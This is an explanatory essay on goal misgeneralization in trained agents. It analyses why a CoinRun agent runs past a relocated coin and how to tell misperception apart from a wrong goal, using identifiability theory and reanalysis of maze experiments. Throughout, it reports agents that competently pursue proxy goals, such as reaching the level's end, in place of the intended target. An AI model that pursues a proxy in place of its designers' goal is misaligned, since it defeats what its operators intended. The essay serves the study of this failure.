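# Misperception or wrong goal: why trained agents miss a target that has been moved or redrawn

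## Agents that act from images, and two readings of a missed target

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game that researchers use to train and test agents. The player's character starts at the left edge of a level, jumps over pits, dodges enemies, and finishes by touching a coin. Every level has a new layout, so memorizing a route does not help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable spot in each level. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

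Two explanations fit. The agent may not want the coin, having learned only to reach the right-hand end, where the coin happened to be. Or it may want the coin but not recognize it, because it has only ever seen coins beside a wall. ("Want" is shorthand for whatever in the trained program steers it to one place rather than another.) We can't tell which is right from the run alone, because an agent that wanted coins and could not see one would also have good reason to run right, where coins had always been.

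### Learning from reward and pictures

The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In this version of CoinRun, touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. Nobody labels the coin for the agent, so it can learn about coins only from the pictures that came before a reward of 10.

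Those pictures are not the whole game. The *state* of the environment is everything that is true of it at a given moment, including the coordinates of the coin, the enemies and the platforms. The agent receives only an *observation*, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

$$o_{t+1} = O(w_{t+1}, \epsilon_{t+1}),$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is the state at step $t+1$, $\epsilon_{t+1}$ is random noise, and $O$ is the function that turns a state into what the agent gets. Information can drop out on the way. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article from 2020 about another CoinRun agent, describes the observation in this game: a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, 12,288 numbers in all, with the character in the centre and only the nearby part of the level in view. That agent had no memory, and neither did the one that missed the moved coin, so each move depends on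 the current picture alone. Once the coin has scrolled off the edge, no trace of it remains in the agent's input.

The *policy* is the trained function that turns an observation into an action, and here it is a convolutional neural network. Its early layers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of yellow, wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses over wider areas, until some respond to whole objects. This design should in principle make a coin easy to spot anywhere, but layers that cover a wide area also take in the coin's surroundings, so a response learned from coins beside walls may weaken when the wall is missing.

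The network ends in two outputs. The *actor* is the policy itself, and gives a probability for each possible move. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, counting later reward a little less than earlier reward:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Langosco's team set the discount $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.05. During training, the algorithm compares what followed an action with what the critic had predicted, and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted. The critic never chooses a move, so the actor can choose moves that the critic rates as poor, as jbkjr and Langosco (2021) note in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same experiments. Even if the critic's estimate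 rose when a coin came into view, that would therefore not prove that the agent heads for coins.

### What the training levels left open

A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the environments an agent trains in and those it meets later. Moving the coin is a small shift, since the hazards, drawings and controls stay the same. It matters because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. The end could therefore serve as a *proxy goal*, something an agent may pursue instead of the target because the two always went together. In training, an agent that headed for the end earned the same reward as one that headed for the coin.

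*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this with two proportions. A level is distinguishing if the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior on it. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ after deployment, with $\alpha < \beta$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. With the coin fixed at the end of every training level, $\alpha$ is zero.

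Langosco and colleagues point out that the training levels must also vary enough in other respects to produce a skilful agent with the wrong destination. Otherwise the agent will memorize sequences of moves and fail when anything changes. They also expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the real target, and "keep moving right" is very easy to learn.

The same levels also left recognition untested. An agent that heads right until the level ends does not need to detect coins, and one that looks for coins needs to detect them only beside a wall. Training penalized neither shortcoming, so training with a coin that never moved could have produced an agent with the wrong goal, an agent that fails to recognize its target, or an agent with both defects. We cannot tell which from the training procedure alone.

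### Goal misgeneralization, defined by behaviour

What the coin agent did is usually called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues, who first demonstrated it experimentally, define it by the agent's behavior. Let $R$ be the reward on which the designers trained the agent, the "intended objective". The agent misgeneralizes its goal if, under a distribution shift, it earns little of $R$ because it keeps acting capably "yet appears to optimize a different reward" $R' \neq R$. They call $R'$ the "behavioral objective" and give a formal test of whether a path looks goal-directed. For the coin agent, $R'$ would be something like progress to the right. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent loses the skill to do anything useful, and dies or gets stuck.

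Because the definition uses the word "appears", it can be applied without looking inside the agent. The paper introduces the idea with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in its new position and competently travels to the wrong place. Taken literally, this is a perceptual failure, since the coin is in the picture and the network does not recognize it. The agent still meets the definition because it plays well, gets little reward, and acts as if it were after something else. Goal misgeneralization in this sense is therefore compatible with misperception.

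Other perceptual failures are capability failures. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure with an agent whose input image they had corrupted by changing the contrast. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped a three-dimensional navigation agent's observation vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Both changes affected everything the agent saw. In *selective blindness*, by contrast, a defect affects only one kind of object, so the agent may keep its other skills and still play in a way that looks purposeful.

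An experiment in *Understanding RL Vision* shows that an agent can be blind to one kind of object and still play well otherwise. The researchers identified a feature that their CoinRun agent used to detect buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards, and edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to them. Over 10,000 levels, the agent's losses to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, with no statistically measurable effect on its other abilities. Someone who only watched the edited agent play might conclude that it no longer cared about avoiding buzzsaws. The blindness was only partial, since the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them completely invisible. The researchers also created the blindness deliberately, and for a hazard, so the experiment leaves open whether ordinary training makes agents blind to a coin.

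Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition. It does not require an inner goal or a "desire" either, but it does require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. This divides perceptual failures, somewhat oddly, by whether tuning can fix them. If the coin is missing from the image, tuning will not help the agent find it, so the case is a capability failure. If the agent's coin detector works only beside walls, a few extra examples might fix it, in which case the agent counts as capable and its failure can still count as goal misgeneralization.

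### Four questions

Neither definition separates the two readings of the missed coin. To do that, one has to follow the target from the picture to the move:

1. Is the target in the observation?
2. Does the network recognize it?
3. Does recognition affect where the agent goes?
4. If so, does something stronger override it?

An agent misperceives when the target is missing from its observation, or when the target is present but the network does not recognize it. The target may be missing because it is off screen, or because shrinking the image for the agent erased it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed the latter in a maze game in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

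If the network recognizes the target but this makes no difference to the route, the agent has a wrong goal in the plainest sense. It also has a wrong goal, though a less complete one, if recognition draws it towards the target, as the designers wanted, but a stronger tendency overrides this. One such tendency is to return to the *training place*, the spot where the target used to stand. If recognition guides the agent and nothing overrides it, but the agent still misses, perhaps because the jump is too hard, the problem is a lack of skill.

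Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ask nearly the same questions about robot arms that reach for an object's old location. They ask whether visual grounding, the ability to locate in the image the object that a word names, is lost, retained but unused, or overridden, and they warn that the arm's behaviour alone does not show what determines where it reaches. This warning has theoretical support from Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), who prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even for a competent agent with a known objective, behaviour in one environment may not determine what it will choose in a changed one, because different internal models of the world can fit the same behaviour.

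If the network does not recognize the target, nobody can tell whether the agent would pursue a target it did recognize. Recognition therefore has to be tested first, and a finding of misperception leaves the goal untested. The coin agent could fail to recognize moved coins and also have no goal of reaching them.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The two readings predict different behaviour if the experimenters leave the target in its new place but make it recognizable again, for instance by enlarging it or restoring its old colour. An agent that had only misperceived the target should now go to it, while an agent with a wrong goal should recognize it and pass it again.

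They also need different repairs. Misperception can be repaired with a better picture or with training that shows the target in more surroundings, while a wrong goal requires training in which the proxy and the target lead to different actions and following the proxy earns less reward. One common repair, varying the target's position during training, does both. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But those levels give the agent practice in recognizing coins in new places as well as a reason to go to them, so the repair's success does not show which defect it cured.

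Fixing the wrong defect can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the next state and one that scores predicted states for reward. Better prediction should make capability failures rarer, but if the scoring is systematically biased, it also lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent has no such explicit planner, so the argument applies only loosely. Still, if an agent does not seek coins, better vision would not make it go to them, and might help it reach the wall faster.

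Langosco and colleagues suggest that wrong goals may be the more dangerous defect, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. The navigation agent of Shah and colleagues gives this some support. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and scored far below a random policy. But a skilled agent that misperceives its surroundings can also do harm. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a pizza-delivery drone that has a friendly goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

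The problem also arises with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid given as text. They trained small classifiers to decode, from the model's internal activity, where it located itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this decoded map, which suggests that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. That figure is probably too high, because the decoded maps matched only about 70% of the real squares, and some of the mismatches may be the classifiers' errors rather than the model's. A wrong move can also look right by chance when the decoded goal is off by a square or two. Over all moves, the model's choices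 fitted the real grid better than the decoded one.

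## What a competent path shows and what it leaves open

Whether an agent leaves its route for a target depends on how strongly it recognizes the target, how much that recognition counts when it picks a move, and how far out of the way the target lies. A small model can hold all three. Let $d$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of recognition. Let $w$ be the longest detour, in steps, that the agent would make for a target it recognized perfectly, and let $c$ be the length of the detour that a particular level requires. The agent turns aside when

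$$d \times w > c.$$

Real networks are messier than this, but the model is enough to show where the ambiguity comes from. Take five invented agents, all of which run right unless a coin makes them turn aside:

| Agent | $d$ | $w$ | $d \times w$ | 3-step detour | 10-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees coins and seeks them | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | turns aside | turns aside |
| Blind to coins | 0 | 20 | 0 | runs past | runs past |
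| Indifferent to coins | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | runs past | runs past |
| Sees them faintly, seeks them strongly | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | turns aside | runs past |
| Sees them well, seeks them weakly | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | turns aside | runs past |

The blind agent and the indifferent agent run past every coin, however short the detour, so we couldn't tell them apart from recordings of their runs. The last two agents don't ignore coins, but they are just as hard to tell apart, because both take a three-step detour but not a four-step one. By trying many lengths of detour, an experimenter could work out that the product is about 4, but not what the two factors are, because $0.2 \times 20$, $0.8 \times 5$ and $1 \times 4$ would all result in the same runs.

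Hits are more informative than misses. An agent that regularly leaves its route to touch coins must have both $d$ and $w$ above zero. An agent that runs past them may lack either, or it may have both and not turn because the detour is too long. Even a short detour can deter an agent that is strongly attracted to something at the end of the level, because the detour delays its arrival there. Such an agent may pass a coin that it recognizes and would otherwise have collected.

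In the training levels, where the coin was fixed, $c$ was zero. All five agents would have touched the coin, so a perfect training score is consistent with every row of the table. After the coin was moved, the real CoinRun agent behaved like an agent with a low product. The product may not have been zero, because Langosco and colleagues found that the agent touched moved coins more often than an agent that treats coins as invisible would by accident. Weak recognition and weak interest both remain possible explanations.

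### Agents and devices

To say that a system has the wrong goal, we need a way to distinguish goal-directed movement from blundering. Langosco's team took theirs from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by what those things want. The paper defines a *device* as a system described by its response to each input, and an *agent* as a system described by what it optimizes, from which its individual moves follow.

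The same object can often be described both as a device and as an agent, and the better description is the one that predicts its behaviour more concisely. A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead, is well described as an agent. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. So an agent in this sense doesn't need an inner planner or an explicit representation of a goal.

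Langosco and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let $\tau$ be an observed path, $R$ a possible objective and $\delta$ a possible device. Each objective and each device gets a prior weight $\eta$, and the two descriptions then assign the path these probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_\delta p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid \delta)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(\delta).$$

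A low-scoring policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its paths $\tau$ in the test environment. If the agent and device descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a path came from an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)/(p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau))$.

The team tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate objectives were to reach one particular square, with every accessible square weighted equally, or to reach the target wherever it stood. The candidate devices were rules that choose a move based on what is directly ahead: an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal. Both kinds of candidate could make random errors. The team then scripted four kinds of path and scored them. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a more probable path.

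| Path | How the team generated it | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Shortest way to the fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Goal moved; shortest way to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | New start; up to 50 random moves, unless the path meets the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
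| Robust | Goal moved; shortest way to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing path, the logarithms differ by 15.9, so the agent description makes the path about $e^{15.9}$, or 8 million, times as probable as the device description does. For the capability failure, the difference is about 3 in favor of the device description. (The rounded logarithms give a probability of 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of 2.6, which is within rounding error.) Neither description fits that path well. Fifty moves picked at random from four directions have a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$, so the device description does about as well as guessing and the agent description slightly worse.

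The test does what Langosco's team wanted: it separates walking to the wrong square from stumbling about. But the script for the misgeneralizing path never consults the new position of the goal. It takes the shortest way to the old place, as an indifferent agent would if it simply liked that place, and as a blind agent would if it wanted the goal and went where the goal had always been. Both therefore give the path the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged:

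$$\frac{P(\text{blind} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{indifferent} \mid \tau)} = \underbrace{\frac{p(\tau \mid \text{blind})}{p(\tau \mid \text{indifferent})}}_{=\,1} \times \frac{P(\text{blind})}{P(\text{indifferent})}.$$

More such paths would leave the odds unchanged, because each one multiplies them by 1. The question of faulty perception does not come up in the gridworld calculation, because every candidate agent knows the map and plans on it correctly. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues does allow an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, so one could add candidates with faulty perception, but the likelihood ratio on these paths would still be 1.

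The gridworld also validates the definition only on scripted paths. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define. For the trained CoinRun agent, they instead inferred a goal from its behavior and acknowledged that other goals might fit, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. They ran further experiments to test whether the agent was pursuing the wall or a direction. But both are wrong goals, so choosing between them does not rule out that the agent failed to perceive the coin.

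### Damage to all of vision and damage to part of it

The agent has to recognize many things besides the coin, and each can have its own $d$ and $w$. In the slides of Langosco and colleagues, altering the contrast changed every $d$ at once, and nobody would mistake the resulting incompetence for a new goal.

An agent that clears pits and dodges saws all the way to the wall can't have vision that failed in that way. Jumping a saw at the right moment requires the agent to both recognize the saw and respond to it, so a long clean run is good evidence that $d \times w$ is high for the hazards. It isn't evidence about $d$ for coins, because nothing in the run depended on it.

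The 2020 experiment that blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws shows how far the two can come apart. The researchers made a second edit as well, against enemies that move left, and counted the levels that each version lost to each hazard, in per cent:

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
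| Edited against buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited against left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited, buzzsaws not drawn | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit harmed mostly the skill it was aimed at. The second also slightly harmed the agent's handling of enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The version edited to handle buzzsaws worse still finished about 87% of its levels, so anyone who judged it by overall success would have called it capable.

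The last row lets us estimate how blind to saws the first edit made the agent. If the rise from 0.37% to 32.20% represents complete blindness, the first edit produced $(12.76 - 0.37)/(32.20 - 0.37)$, or about 39% of it. Repeated edits raised this to roughly 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers concluded that the network had other ways of detecting saws besides the feature they had removed. That is a reason to doubt that an agent would often go completely blind to one object while the rest of its vision stayed perfect, at least when training forced it to notice that object.

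An agent could finish every training level without noticing the fixed coin. Its competence is still weak evidence that it can see the coin, because the network processes all objects with the same early filters, and a network that can pick out a saw in an image 64 pixels wide probably has filters fine enough to detect a coin. But the later layers must also have learned to use the output of those filters to recognize coins away from walls, and clean jumps are no evidence that they did.

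A competent path thus rules out causes that would impair the agent's whole performance, such as a distorted image, a picture too coarse to show any small object, or a loss of control over movement. Any cause that affects only the target remains possible.

### Any preference fits any behaviour, given suitable errors

The trade-off between $d$ and $w$ is a special case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents its preferences, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those preferences into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Here $w$ is part of the reward and $d$ is part of the planner.

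Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The run past the coin therefore has at least these explanations:

- The agent wants to reach the right-hand end, and plans well.
- It wants coins, does not recognize them away from walls, and heads for where they used to be.
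- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this run regardless.
- It wants to make exactly the moves that it makes, and looks one step ahead.
- It wants to stay away from the right-hand end, and always picks the worst move for the purpose.

Only the top two are worth taking seriously. The others matter because behaviour alone doesn't rule them out, and observing more of it would not help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows the agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every possible state. If an agent is known to act optimally, an observer can often resolve ambiguity about its reward by watching it in well-chosen environments. That method can fail when the agent's errors are unknown as well as its reward.

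Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help identify the right planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code produce any of the contrived pairs, so these are always close to the simplest available. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

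They also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the contrived ones. This part of their argument is weaker. Human preferences and biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate it. If so, a search for the simplest explanation might find the sensible one or something close to it, though the problem with the reversed sign would remain.

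An example in their appendix is similar to the case of the coin. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These explanations give Alice opposite preferences and opposite estimates of Bob's hand, but either would lead her to call.

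Armstrong and Mindermann see two ways to separate Alice's beliefs from her preferences. One is to read her algorithm. If it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half, she is after Bob. This works only if the variable labelled as an estimate of winning really is one, and the variables in a brain or a trained network have no labels. The other way is to watch Alice when she *knows* what Bob holds. Her beliefs are then fixed, so her choice shows her preferences. Making a coin impossible to overlook does much the same for a trained agent. They add that even this method relies on many assumptions about people that the observer did not get from the behaviour.

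### What assumptions and interventions add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. With quite modest assumptions, an experimenter who can also choose the situations can learn a lot about the agent's goal.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated walkers in three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had passages through them, which some walkers didn't notice. In two of the mazes, a walker who preferred pink but missed the passages could not reach the pink goal and went to yellow. Its route looked like that of a walker who preferred yellow. In the other maze, the way to pink was open, and the walker took it.

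An inference method that assumed that walkers see everything concluded, confidently and wrongly, that this walker preferred yellow, since it had gone there twice out of three times. Rane and colleagues then had the method infer two things together, the reward and the map as the walker understood it:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}),$$

where $\zeta$ is the observed route and $\tilde{T}$ the walker's version of how the maze works. This method correctly inferred a preference for pink from the same three routes. A hundred human participants who watched the routes gave answers much closer to the joint method's than to the other's.

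The success depended on the maze with the open way, where what the walker saw no longer mattered, and on there being only a few possible errors. A walker either noticed passages or did not, and otherwise planned sensibly. The researchers had built their simulated walkers to fit these possibilities, so the correct explanation was always among the candidates. Someone studying a trained network can't be sure of this. The walkers also overlooked a passage rather than the goal itself, though the ambiguity has the same structure.

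Unless the data include a situation where the blind spot stops mattering, joint inference can only report the ambiguity. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred a person's preferences and beliefs together from her walk past some restaurants. In one case, a noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it. If she firmly believes the shop is open, the observed route is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot. If she does not believe it is open, how much she likes noodles doesn't affect how plausible the route is. In the terms used for the coin, the path carries no information about $w$ when $d$ is zero. Evans and colleagues note that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences, in which case their method returns a range of explanations with a probability for each.

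We can sometimes calculate how much an assumption about an AI's goal helps to predict its choices. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and ask which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. For each treatment they compute a guaranteed preference, the minimum strength with which the AI must prefer it to the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule a treatment out only if the guaranteed preference for the other is above zero. If the AI understands its training environment and pursues exactly the outcome on record, the guaranteed preferences are −0.4 and −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If it pursues a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumed link between proxy and outcome, both are −1, the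 bottom of the scale, so the observer learns nothing about the AI's preference.

Even the strongest of these assumptions isn't enough to predict the AI's choice in this example. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds, but the expression that Bellot and colleagues use to rule out an action also approaches −1 as a new circumstance becomes rarer in training. For an agent that has only met coins at the end of a level, a coin anywhere else is such a circumstance, so the training runs alone could not rule out either collecting it or passing it.

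An experimenter who draws the missed coin larger hopes to raise $d$ without changing $w$. If that raised $d$ to 0.9 for the first table's blind agent, its product would rise from 0 to 18, while the indifferent agent's would stay at 0. This test works only if size affects recognition alone. An agent that turned aside for the large coin might instead have wanted large coins all along, though that would be a strange preference to acquire in levels where every coin was of ordinary size.

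Knowing how the agent was trained helps with some oddities of that kind but not all, because the reward depended only on what the agent did. An agent that wants to avoid the wall but reliably picks the worst way to do so would have earned the same reward as one that wants to reach it. We dismiss this possibility because we don't believe that networks learn in such a roundabout way. That belief seems reasonable, but it isn't based on the runs.

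### If recognition and weight are not separate

A more basic objection is that the question of whether $d$ or $w$ is zero may have no answer. Training didn't require the coin agent to work out first that there is a coin on the left and then what coins are worth. It may have learned a set of responses, such as "keep going when there is a yellow curve beside a tall wall", that don't separate recognition from preference. In that case, nothing in the agent would correspond to $d$ or $w$ alone.

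The question does have an answer for some systems, because they are built to output $d$ and no one has to infer it from the route. *StopWatch* (2026) describes a navigation system that searches for a named object and has a separate perception model, which reports whether the object is in view and how far away it is. For each failed search, the researchers looked up what this model had reported at the moment that decided the outcome. It was wrong about whether the object was in view in 43% of the failures, and wrong about the distance in 26%.

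However, an agent's separate parts don't always fail separately. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach each one. It accepts the division into capability and goal as sensible "from a behavioral standpoint", but points out that judging a target is itself a capability, since the agent has to understand whether and how it could get there. An agent that wrongly believes it can reach a bad target will pursue the wrong thing because of a mistake about the world. Correcting the estimate reduces both kinds of failure.

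Even the buzzsaw edit is less clear than the word "blind" suggests. The researchers left the response to saws in the layer where they had found it and changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer used that response. Someone measuring the earlier layer would conclude that the network still detected the saws but ignored them, while someone measuring a later layer would conclude that it had largely stopped detecting them. The agent's deaths on the saws fit both conclusions, so whether the edit lowered $d$ or $w$ depends on where in the network one chooses to say recognition ends.

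We can at least test whether a single number can describe how strongly the agent recognizes the coin. If $d \times w$ is roughly right, redrawing the coin should multiply the longest detour the agent will make by the same factor in every kind of level. Suppose a larger coin raises that limit from 4 steps to 12 in levels with a weak pull to the right. In levels where the limit was 2 steps, it should then rise to about 6. If the factor varies widely between kinds of level, "how strongly it recognizes the coin" is not a single property of the agent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It infers a single hidden belief from a model's answers to questions about probability, then measures how well that belief predicts the model's decisions, which were not used in the inference.

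If an agent fails such a test, we can still ask whether any redrawing of the coin would make the agent go to it, with the network unchanged. This question is narrower and has a definite answer. The redrawn object must still be a coin, because the agent might approach something else, such as a piece of wall, for other reasons. If some redrawing works, a better picture would have prevented the failure, whatever the network contains; otherwise, the agent needs different weights. The answer may differ between kinds of level, in which case the agent has no single defect.

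## Targets that are lost or too small in the agent's image

Researchers usually watch an agent through sharper images than the agent receives, so they may see a target that is missing from its observation. This happened in a maze experiment that Langosco and colleagues ran to test whether an agent would follow colour or shape. In training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so no location could serve as a proxy goal. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

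The team concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than by shape, which is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted it to collect lines. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem similarly almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. The team's conclusion assumes, however, that the agent's image contained both objects and had enough pixels to show their shapes.

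### Lines that vanish when the picture shrinks

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result with the original code, they found that the line or the gem was often missing from the agent's image. The game draws a maze at 512 by 512 pixels for people and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so one pixel replaces each 8 by 8 block. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is about 20 pixels wide on a person's screen but only 2 or 3 pixels wide in the agent's image. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object did appear, it was 1 to 4 coloured pixels. The line probably disappears more often because it is thin and can fall between the points kept when the image is shrunk.

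We can estimate how this affects the 89% by assuming that the line and the gem vanish from the image independently and that the agent has no preference between them. If only one is in its image, the agent goes to that one. If both are, it picks one at random, and if neither is, it reaches one or the other by chance.

| Objects in the agent's picture | Share of levels | How often this agent takes the gem |
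|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 50% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% |

This agent takes the gem in 65% of levels, simply because gems more often remain visible after the image is shrunk. It has a choice in only 40% of levels.

Still, 65% is well short of 89%. Suppose that the real agent took the gem in every level where at least one object was missing. To reach 89% overall, its share in the levels that showed both must have been

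$$\frac{0.89 - 0.60}{0.40} = 72.5\%.$$

That is the minimum under these assumptions. If the agent took the gem whenever it was the only object visible, and half the time when the gem was missing, the share is 97.5%. If objects vanish together more or less often than they would by chance, the minimum lies between 63% and 78%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result "relatively weak" because of the missing lines. On these rough numbers, missing lines alone don't explain the result, and they could even make the preference look weaker than it is.

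Nobody can compute the exact correction from the published numbers, because that requires knowing which objects survived the shrinking in each run and which one the agent took. Langosco and colleagues published only the total, and the rates of vanishing come from a different sample of levels. Their exclusions also changed the mix of levels by an unknown amount. They left out runs in which the line blocked the way to the gem, but mention no such rule for runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line. If they kept those runs, even an agent heading for the line would have touched the gem first, which would also make the 89% too high.

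The loss of shape is a bigger problem for their conclusion than the loss of whole objects. A diagonal line that has shrunk to one pixel keeps its colour but loses its direction. Even in levels that showed both objects, the agent had little except colour to tell them apart. An agent that wanted lines above all might have taken the gem because yellow was the only feature of a line it had reliably seen.

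The shrinking also affected training. If the yellow line was missing from about half of the training pictures, the agent often earned its reward by reaching something it could not see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as learning to go to a yellow line when it saw one. Such a routine would look competent in the test and take the agent to whichever object the wall led to first.

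### The maze redrawn

The drawings had two more faults. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Both probably biased the agent against the gem, the first by making the gem a poorer match for the training target and the second by making the red line a better one. A few stray pixels hardly matter at full size, but when only one to four pixels of an object remain in the agent's image, a yellow one could be much of what the agent sees of that object.

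Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore rebuilt the environment:

- They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off, so that a yellow line and a yellow gem matched exactly.
- They fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares with no padding around it, which makes a square almost 13 pixels wide in the agent's picture.
- They removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the only way to the other.
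- They made either object end the test run.

They also measured how often an agent touches something by accident. On its way to a yellow line, an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. Taking one object first in 80% of runs therefore already counts as a full preference in this maze. (The original 89% isn't comparable, since it comes from different mazes and leaves out many of the accidental touches.)

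The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line in the new maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as did most of the agents they later trained with other random seeds. A preference for the gem can therefore arise when both objects are plainly in the picture, so lost pixels were not the whole explanation. This doesn't settle why the original agent took the gem, because an agent trained on pictures with missing lines may have learned something else.

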